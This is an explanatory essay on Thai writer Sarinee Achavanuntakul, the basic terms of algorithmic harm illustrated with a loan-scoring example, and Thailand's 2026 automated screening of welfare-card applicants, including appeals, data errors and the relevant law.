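# Sarinee Achavanuntakul's Thai-language essays on AI ethics and algorithmic harms

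## Who Sarinee Achavanuntakul is and where she writes

Sarinee Achavanuntakul (สฤณี อาชวานันทกุล) is a Thai writer, translator and researcher who lives in Bangkok and blogs under the name "Fringer". She trained in finance and left banking to write. Since then she has helped found a digital rights group, an investigative news site, two publishing houses and several organisations that study how Thai companies and banks treat people and the environment. Her connection to artificial intelligence is through her digital rights work, and it is much less well documented than her connection to finance. No essay, talk or book on AI appears in the published profiles of her.

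Achavanuntakul earned a bachelor's degree in economics at Harvard and an MBA in finance at New York University, then spent almost a decade in commercial and investment banking. Her last position, according to Koktail Magazine's profile, *Sarinee Achavanuntakul*, was executive director of Hunter Advisory Ltd. The magazine quotes a description of her as someone who "builds bridges with words". According to her own profile on the publishing platform Issuu, *Sarinee Achavanuntakul*, she has written or translated over 60 books since 2006. The profile is undated, so the count may well be higher now.

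### Her organisations

Achavanuntakul co-founded Thai Netizen Network, which, of her affiliations, is closest to the subject of AI. The group works under the Foundation for Internet and Civic Culture and campaigns for digital rights and civil liberties, meaning people's freedoms online and their protection against misuse of their data. She also co-founded two publishers, Open Worlds and Salt.

Achavanuntakul launched ThaiPublica, an online investigative news site, with a group of experienced journalists in September 2011. Sarah Marshall described its founding in *ThaiPublica investigative journalism and cute data visualisations*, written when the site was nearly two years old. Before the launch, Achavanuntakul was writing a monthly column for the business paper Prachachat Turakij, where she got to know the executive editor, Boonlarp Poosuwan. The two used to commiserate about the state of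 the Thai media and its falling advertising revenue. Achavanuntakul had begun reading ProPublica, an American non-profit that publishes investigative reporting online and is funded by philanthropy, and she proposed a Thai counterpart. She advised Poosuwan to quit her job, and Poosuwan did.

Sympathetic private backers funded ThaiPublica at first. The site then supported itself by selling banner advertising together with sponsorship of public conferences, which it held every two or three months. It had six journalists and about 7,000 to 10,000 readers a day, too few to earn much from advertising alone. Its strength was public finance. One reporter had covered the finance ministry and another the central bank, each for 15 years. According to Achavanuntakul, ThaiPublica was among the first outlets to examine the government's rice-pledging scheme in detail.

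She was less satisfied with the site's form, which she told Marshall was still "pretty much print media on the web", and she wanted its reporters to learn to work with data. ThaiPublica used grant money from the Thai Health Foundation to commission three interactive graphics from the design company Opendream. One showed government spending in cartoon form and let readers decide how they would divide the money. Achavanuntakul hoped to draw the public into "reporting and making sense of information".

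*The journalist*, an interview with her in the Bangkok magazine BK, helps explain why a site about public money seemed worthwhile. Asked how Thai society views corruption, she said that people feel unable to do anything about it and that most do not feel directly affected. The damage mostly comes later, when their children get poor public services because the money went to useless projects.

Sal Forest followed in July 2013. Bangkok Post's *Functional reading* describes it as a research and advocacy firm, which fits its record better than Koktail Magazine's phrase, Thailand's first "sustainable business accelerator", with its suggestion of a fund for start-ups. Unlocking Capital for Sustainability's profile, *Sarinee Achavanuntakul*, credits her with more than 35 research projects since 2013, on topics such as business and human rights, food supply chains and the energy transition. She has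 also assessed human rights risks for several large Thai conglomerates. By October 2024, over 1,200 people from government, business and civil society had attended her workshops, some of which covered human rights due diligence, the checks a company makes for harm it may be doing to people.

She also co-founded Fair Finance Thailand, a coalition that assesses the sustainability policies of the country's largest banks, in 2017. In early 2024 she founded Climate Finance Network Thailand, which helps raise money for work on climate change. Unlocking Capital for Sustainability lists two current posts for her, director of the climate network and managing director of Sal Forest, both of which concern sustainability rather than AI.

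### Her outlets and her subjects

Her blog, Fringer (fringer.org), predates most of this work. According to Koktail Magazine, several of her columns and books grew out of it, covering sustainable development, sustainable business and social finance (investment that seeks a social benefit as well as a return). Besides her monthly column in Prachachat Turakij, she wrote regularly on sustainable investment for the business daily Krungthep Turakij and on green business for the environmental magazine Green World. She also sat on ThaiPublica's editorial board.

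None of the profiles gives a title or date for any column, post, talk or book by her on AI or algorithms, so this section has no dated list of such work. As a co-founder of a digital rights group, she may well have views on biased software, but her role in founding it is not evidence of what they are.

ThaiPublica's coverage calls for similar care because the site publishes other columnists on AI. Suntharanurak's (2026) column, *รู้จัก GIRAI….เมื่อโลกก้าวข้าม Responsible AI บนกระดาษ* ("Getting to know GIRAI: when the world moves beyond responsible AI on paper"), introduced Thai readers to the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how countries govern the technology. The column shows that the outlet covers the subject, but it is not evidence of Achavanuntakul's opinions.

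### Five terms and a lender's scoring program

Discussions of harm from AI in both Thai and English rely on a few terms, which can be explained with the example of a loan application. The example is realistic, since ธีร์มกร lists loan decisions and fraud detection among the uses of AI in finance in *ธรรมาภิบาลการใช้ปัญญาประดิษฐ์ในภาคธุรกิจ* ("Governance of the use of AI in the business sector").

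An **algorithm** (อัลกอริทึม) is a fixed procedure, usually run by a computer, that turns data into a result such as a score or a decision. For example, a lender's program might give an applicant 40 points for a payslip, 30 for two years at the same address and 30 for repaying an earlier loan on time, then approve anyone with at least 70. A factory clerk with a payslip and a settled address who has never borrowed scores 70 and gets the loan. A market trader with a settled address and a repaid loan scores 60 and is refused. She has shown that she repays her debts, but she has no employer to give her a payslip.

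Here a person chose the points. In many newer systems, a computer works them out from the records of past borrowers and may use hundreds of factors instead of three.

**Algorithmic bias** is a systematic error in a computer system that treats some groups worse than others. Proving it requires looking at many applications, because a single rejected trader may just have been unlucky. Suppose 1,000 clerks and 1,000 traders apply for loans, and 900 people in each group would repay. If the program rejects 90 of the reliable clerks and 360 of the reliable traders, its wrongful refusal rate is 10% for clerks and 40% for traders. The lender can't see this mistake in its books, because people who never received a loan had no chance to repay it.

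Some writers use the term more broadly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies it to disparate outcomes in general, whether or not anyone can point to an error. If traders really do default more often than clerks, a higher refusal rate for traders might involve no mistake in prediction. Under this broader usage, the term would still apply because the outcomes are disparate, and people could still argue about whether the refusal rate was fair.

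The encyclopedia also notes that "algorithmic bias" is shorthand for problems at any stage of building and using a system. With the lender, the problem could start when someone decides to use a payslip as a proxy for steady income. It could come from old records that contain few traders because earlier loan officers rarely lent to them. Or the program might work well in a factory district and badly in a market town. Each problem needs a different fix, and more data will not help much if the original question was poor.

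**Automated decision-making** means using a computer to make decisions about people, with little or no human judgement in each case. The lender could use the same score in two ways. A loan officer might see the score of 60, telephone the trader, ask for her account book and approve the loan. Or the program might send a refusal by text message within seconds. Only the second is fully automated, though an officer who approves every result without looking comes close.

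Automation also lets a mistake harm more people, because a faulty loan program repeats its error wherever the lender installs it, while a prejudiced loan officer harms only the customers of one branch. The mathematician and former Wall Street analyst Cathy O'Neil makes scale part of her complaint in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. In a review of the book, *'Weapons of math destruction'*, Kissler reports her charge that such models are opaque, unfair and massively scalable, and that they increasingly influence college admissions, employment and insurance premiums.

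**Opacity** is the inability of those affected by a decision to learn how it was reached. The lender's table of points is short, and the trader cannot see it only because the lender keeps it secret. A program with hundreds of factors may be hard to explain even for the staff who run it. Either way, the trader does not know that her application failed because of the payslip, so she has no reason to offer other proof of her income. She may not even suspect that anything went wrong. Bangkok Bank (2026) warned in a research note of bias (อคติ) and unfair decisions that happen so smoothly that users fail to notice them.

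**Accountability** means that a named person or body must explain a decision, correct it and answer for the harm. Publishing the table of points would make the lender's decision less opaque, but the trader would still not have her loan. She needs someone at the lender who must tell her why she was refused, can check her account book and reverse the result, and must answer for the harm if the refusal was wrong. If the lender bought its program from a software company, it can be unclear who is accountable, because each firm can refer her to the other. Bangkok Bank translates accountability as ความรับผิดชอบ, which is also the everyday Thai word for responsibility, so a call for it in a Thai text may refer to anything from a general sense of duty to an office with the power to overturn a decision. People refused a loan, or the monthly allowance on Thailand's state welfare card, most need an office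 with that power.

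## Her writing on algorithmic bias, opacity and accountability

No essay or talk by Achavanuntakul has turned up on algorithmic bias, opacity, accountability or personal data, so her views on them are unknown. The closest evidence is a campaign by Thai Netizen Network, the digital rights group she co-founded, but it concerned control of the internet rather than AI.

The campaign opposed the Single Gateway, a Thai government plan to route the country's international internet traffic through one state-controlled point. According to Carnegie Endowment (2017), experts warned of connection failures, obstructed data flows and breaches of confidentiality, all of which could put off foreign investors, while online gamers worried about slower games and exposure of their personal data. In an unofficial online poll of 500 people, more than 90% disagreed with the plan, although such polls mostly attract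 people who already care about the subject.

Thai Netizen Network and other civic groups, including the Internet Foundation for the Development of Thailand, started a Change.org petition explaining how the plan would probably affect internet users. Other opponents used discussion forums, and some resorted to secret cyber attacks.

Even a statement of her own on the Single Gateway would be little evidence of her views on algorithms, because protecting privacy does not ensure fairness. A lender could keep a market trader's data confidential and still turn her down because she has no payslip. The two aims can also conflict. To find out whether its program wrongly rejects more traders than clerks, the lender has to record who is a trader, and so hold more personal data.

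### Are human officials any better?

Critics of automated decisions have to answer the objection that human officials are biased too and may be harder to check. Achavanuntakul has no known reply. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* at least starts from the hope behind this objection. According to the publisher's summary, machines should in theory be fairer because they judge everyone by the same rules. O'Neil argues that in practice the models are unregulated, that people cannot contest them even when they are wrong, and that they reinforce discrimination.

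The objection is strong. In the earlier example, the trader scored 60 when she needed 70. An auditor with access to the program can enter her application again with a payslip added and see the score rise to 100. The auditor can repeat this for thousands of applicants and measure how much the payslip rule lowers the scores of people without an employer. A loan officer is much harder to test. She may decide the same application differently after lunch, or give a respectable reason for a decision she made out of prejudice, perhaps without knowing it.

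But neither the trader nor an outside auditor can run the test if the lender keeps the program secret. Even with access, they could not tell from the program alone how many reliable people it rejects. The lender could find out by approving a random sample of applicants who score below 70 and counting how many repay, but it would lose money on some of those loans.

The trader may also be able to change a loan officer's mind after a refusal by showing her account book, but a program with no field for the book cannot take it into account, however consistently it applies its rules. Loan officers' freedom to consider new evidence also lets them favour people they like, so handing every decision back to them would be a poor remedy. The objection defeats the assumption that human decisions are fairer by default, but it does not answer O'Neil's complaint, because a program that is easy to audit may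 still be impossible to contest.

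## Automated welfare screening in Thailand

Thailand's state welfare card, which many Thais call the "poor card" (บัตรคนจน), gives people on low incomes a monthly allowance and subsidies. In July 2026 a computer check of public and private records rejected about 9.3 million of the 18.8 million people who had registered. No comment by Achavanuntakul has been found on the card or on the screening of applicants for the 5,000-baht Covid-19 payment of 2020, so neither the choice of this case nor the arguments about it come from her.

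A screening system can refuse the card to someone who should get it (an exclusion error) or grant it to someone who should not (an inclusion error). With the same records, a stricter limit usually means that fewer comfortable families get the card but more poor families are refused it. Better records can reduce both errors.

The card had both problems before 2026. Torut (2026) compared changes in recipients' households in rural Thailand with changes in similar households that did not receive the card. Torut found both inclusion and exclusion errors, and no significant evidence that the money had raised recipients' savings or wealth. The government had good reason to review its list, whatever one thinks of how it did so.

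### From registration to appeal

In January 2022 the deputy finance minister, Santi Promphat, said that artificial intelligence would filter out unqualified applicants for low-income cards. Chantanusornsiri (2022) reported in *AI used to issue low-income cards* that the filter would connect to state agencies' systems and check each person's details in real time. Applicants' savings and annual income could each be no more than 100,000 baht. Santi expected 14 to 15 million people to qualify, about the same as the 14.6 million the year before.

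The 2026 round was harsher. Registration ran from 4 to 21 June for people aged 18 or over with incomes of up to 100,000 baht a year, according to the public broadcaster Thai PBS (2026). Most of the names, 12.70 million, were existing cardholders confirming their claim. Another 740,000 came from lists that the interior and social development ministries already held. The remaining 5.38 million were vulnerable people whom the Interior Ministry found through field surveys after earlier rounds had missed them. These figures come from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

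The ministry then matched the names against databases. According to Thairath's *New Poor Card Eligibility Review to Be Presented to Cabinet Today* (2026), more than 46 public and private bodies supplied data, including records of insurance policies, shares in listed companies and other investments. The article also cited unnamed reports that the check could cut the number of cardholders by 20% to 40% and save more than 20 billion baht.

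An applicant had to meet every criterion. The criteria limited income, vehicles and land, and the Finance Ministry proposed capping a person's total loans across all accounts at 100,000 baht, according to Thairath's *Finance Ministry Proposes New Criteria for State Welfare Card 2026 to Cabinet* (2026). RYT9 reported that on 14 July the cabinet removed farmers' debts from the test and dropped a rule about parents whose children claim a tax deduction for them.

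Two days later, the ministry's totals showed that 9.51 million people had passed. About 7.2 million of them already held the card and 2.3 million were new, so more than five million existing cardholders had failed.

From 17 July, people who failed could ask for a review through a website, two government apps or the branches of five banks. The deadline was originally 31 July and was eventually extended to 31 August. According to RYT9's report of 30 September, 5.01 million people asked for a review and 1.75 million of them passed, which brought the total to 11.25 million.

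Those 1.75 million people were not necessarily all wrongly excluded by the first check, because some may have passed after the criteria changed. The business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that in late July the ministry was preparing to ask the cabinet to relax the criteria on vehicles and community enterprises. The ministry's totals do not separate people who passed because their records were corrected from those who passed because the criteria were relaxed. The totals also give no information about the 4.3 million people who failed and never asked for a review. Many were presumably ineligible and knew it, but others may have given up.

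### Does the system learn?

The 2026 screening was almost certainly not machine learning as *AI in Government Services*, from Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), describes it, with computers teaching themselves from large amounts of existing data. Ministers chose the limits, and a computer compared people's records with them. The cabinet could strike out two rules on a Tuesday and the ministry could have results for 18.8 million people by that Thursday. None of the officials who explained the process mentioned training a model on past cases. One of the system's main critics wants to replace it with a scoring system, which suggests that it doesn't already use one.

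The ministry may use machine-learning software for some side task, such as matching misspelt names, but there is no sign of it. Even Santi's 2022 "AI" filter, as he described it, sounds like a fast way to look people up. The card's screening is still automated, because a program that checks fixed limits can refuse millions of people before an official looks at any files.

Ari Score, a separate Finance Ministry project, is a credit score for borrowers who, like the market trader in the earlier loan example, lack the bank statements that salaried employees have. Chantanusornsiri (2025), in *New state credit scoring set to cut rates*, reported that the National Credit Bureau was expected to manage it, using data from a "Data Lake" that the ministry had nearly finished building. No published source connects the score with decisions about the card. A connection would matter because an applicant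 can check her debts against a 100,000-baht limit but can't check a credit score in the same way.

The label "AI" was used just as loosely in 2020, when the government offered 5,000 baht a month for three months to workers whose income the pandemic had hit. The Thaiger's *PM warns not everyone eligible for 5000 baht aid package* reports the prime minister's promise that artificial intelligence would screen the applicants. The screening described in The Nation's *Software sifts through 28.8 million applicants* (2020) looks more like a search of registers. Of 24 million applicants, software at the Department of Provincial Administration rejected 1.7 million; 4.2 million were ineligible because they were farmers or civil servants, and 1.1 million could claim from social security instead.

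The registers were a poor basis for screening. Thai PBS World's *14.5 million Thais eligible for the monthly 5,000-baht state subsidy* reports that only 4.4 million of the 14.5 million people who qualified did so at the first screening. Another 5.3 million had to send in more information about their jobs, and 4.7 million won on appeal, so nearly a third of those who qualified had first been refused. Many did not know why, and The Thaiger's *Computer says no* (2020) describes refused applicants going to the Finance Ministry to ask.

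One complaint to the Ombudsman, who investigates grievances against state bodies, blamed an error by the AI system in screening occupations. Thailand Ombudsman's *Solving problems during the pandemic of COVID-19 in 2020* (2022) repeats that charge but does not uphold it. The Ombudsman concluded that accuracy depended on the information applicants had entered on the website and the data in the agencies' databases, and closed the case because the ministry already offered a review in which officials visited applicants. The Ombudsman also asked the government to look for people who had never applied because they had no smartphone or bank account, or did not know how to register. In its 2026 field surveys, which are probably the best part of the new round, the Interior Ministry looked for much the same people.

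### Limited money and rigid limits

The government argues that the card is meant for the poorest but had increasingly gone to other people. Finance minister Aekniti Nitithanprapas, quoted in Thairath's *Aekniti Urges Review of Two Issues with State Welfare Card* (2026), said that nobody had reviewed the list of over 13 million people for four or five years, and that many complaints concerned the "fake poor". The ministry's permanent secretary, Lawaron Saengsnit, made the same argument, as Bangkokbiznews reported on 18 July. He recalled public complaints about families who were not really poor but in which everyone had a card, and said that the 2.3 million newcomers were definitely worse off than the cardholders who had dropped out.

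That last claim is hard to accept on his word, because the ministry could only know it from the same databases, and Lawaron himself conceded that they might contain some errors. Aekniti called the current data systems inaccurate. Both men said a refusal could help someone by alerting them that a fraudster has used their name to register a company or open an account. That is a real benefit, but a poor person may lose her allowance while she sorts it out.

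Sirikanya Tansakul, deputy leader of the opposition Prachachon Party, thinks the government set the budget first. In Thairath's *Sirikanya Criticizes Overly Strict New Criteria for ‘Poor Card’ Results* (2026), she said the government had budgeted 42 billion baht, down from the usual 50 billion or more, and had intended from the start to cut the list to 9 or 10 million people. Aekniti had already said in early July that the government was not attached to any particular number, according to Bangkokbiznews.

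The figures partly support her. At 300 baht a month, the allowance alone would cost about 47 billion baht a year for the 13.18 million people on the old list, which is more than the 42 billion. July's total of 9.51 million was within her range, but the final list of 11.25 million was not, so if there was a cap, the government dropped it after people complained.

Her objection to the criteria applies whatever anyone's motives are. A pass-or-fail test treats owning more than 10 rai of land (1.6 hectares) or owing more than 100,000 baht as proof that a person is not poor enough, but the land may yield almost nothing and the debt may come from a struggling small business. She proposed a scoring system instead, in Thairath's *“Mai” Strongly Criticizes Poor Management of State Welfare Card System* (2026). A score would let a very low income outweigh a debt slightly over the limit, though it would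 still need a cut-off and would not correct wrong records. Applicants would also find a weighted total harder to check than a plain limit, so the ministry would have to publish the weights.

There were many such cases. Sirikanya cited people whom the databases recorded as owning vehicles they had never owned, and parents whose children had registered motorcycles in their names. According to RYT9, a deputy government spokeswoman described similar cases in late July, including vehicles that the owner had sold without properly transferring them and vehicles that no longer worked. The government told such people to get the record corrected and ask for a review. Sirikanya complained that this left citizens to correct the state's data, at agencies that were not ready for them. The Department of Land Transport, which keeps the vehicle records, had several telephone numbers, but people could not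 get through on any of them.

### A debt of 110,000 baht

A hypothetical seamstress earns 90,000 baht a year and owes 110,000 baht on loans for her sewing machines. Her income is under the 100,000-baht limit, but her debt exceeds the same limit, so the program rejects her. The cabinet's change of 14 July does not help her because her loans are not farm debt. She misses out on 3,600 baht a year, or 4% of her income.

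If she really does owe 110,000 baht, the software applied the eligibility criteria correctly, and auditing it would not help. An official applying the same criteria by hand would have had to refuse her too. The harm comes from the debt limit, which presumably exists because a large loan suggests that a lender thought the borrower could repay it. The cabinet could raise the limit, or exempt small business loans as it exempted farm debt.

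Now suppose the seamstress owes only 55,000 baht, but the program counts her loan twice because two agencies report it. This time the algorithm is at fault. The ministry should correct it and rerun it for everyone, since her appeal wouldn't fix the same mistake for people who hadn't appealed. If the program is working correctly but her lender never recorded a repayment, she needs the lender to correct the record and the ministry to review her case again.

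If she sees only that she failed, she cannot tell which of these happened. A useful notice would give the criterion, the figure the program used, the agency that supplied it and the date. If the debt is real, the notice will not get her the card, but she will at least know that paying off 10,000 baht might get it next time.

People seem to have had a better idea of what counted against them in the 2026 round than with the 2020 payment. By the afternoon of results day, they were already complaining about particular vehicles and plots of land, which they could hardly have done otherwise, but they had trouble finding someone who would fix the problem.

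### What Thai law requires

Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act, as passed in 2019, has no equivalent of the European Union's rule restricting decisions made solely by computer. It does let people see the data an organisation holds about them, and it requires the organisation to keep those data accurate. The Act generally applies to state bodies. It exempts agencies' work on state security, including the state's financial security, but a welfare list would be hard to fit within that exemption.

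The seamstress may get more help from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1996, which binds ministries. With some exceptions, it requires a written administrative order to include the main facts, the legal basis and the reasons, whether a person or a computer did the checking. A refusal of the card looks like such an order, and if it is, a result of "failed" with no explanation would not be enough.

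The official AI ethics guidelines set higher standards but are voluntary. The digital economy ministry's guideline calls for transparency, accountability and fairness, and ETDA advises agencies to keep monitoring how an AI system works once it is running. Neither binds the Finance Ministry or gives a refused applicant grounds to sue. The Finance Ministry could also argue, with some justification, that a program comparing debts with a fixed limit is not AI.
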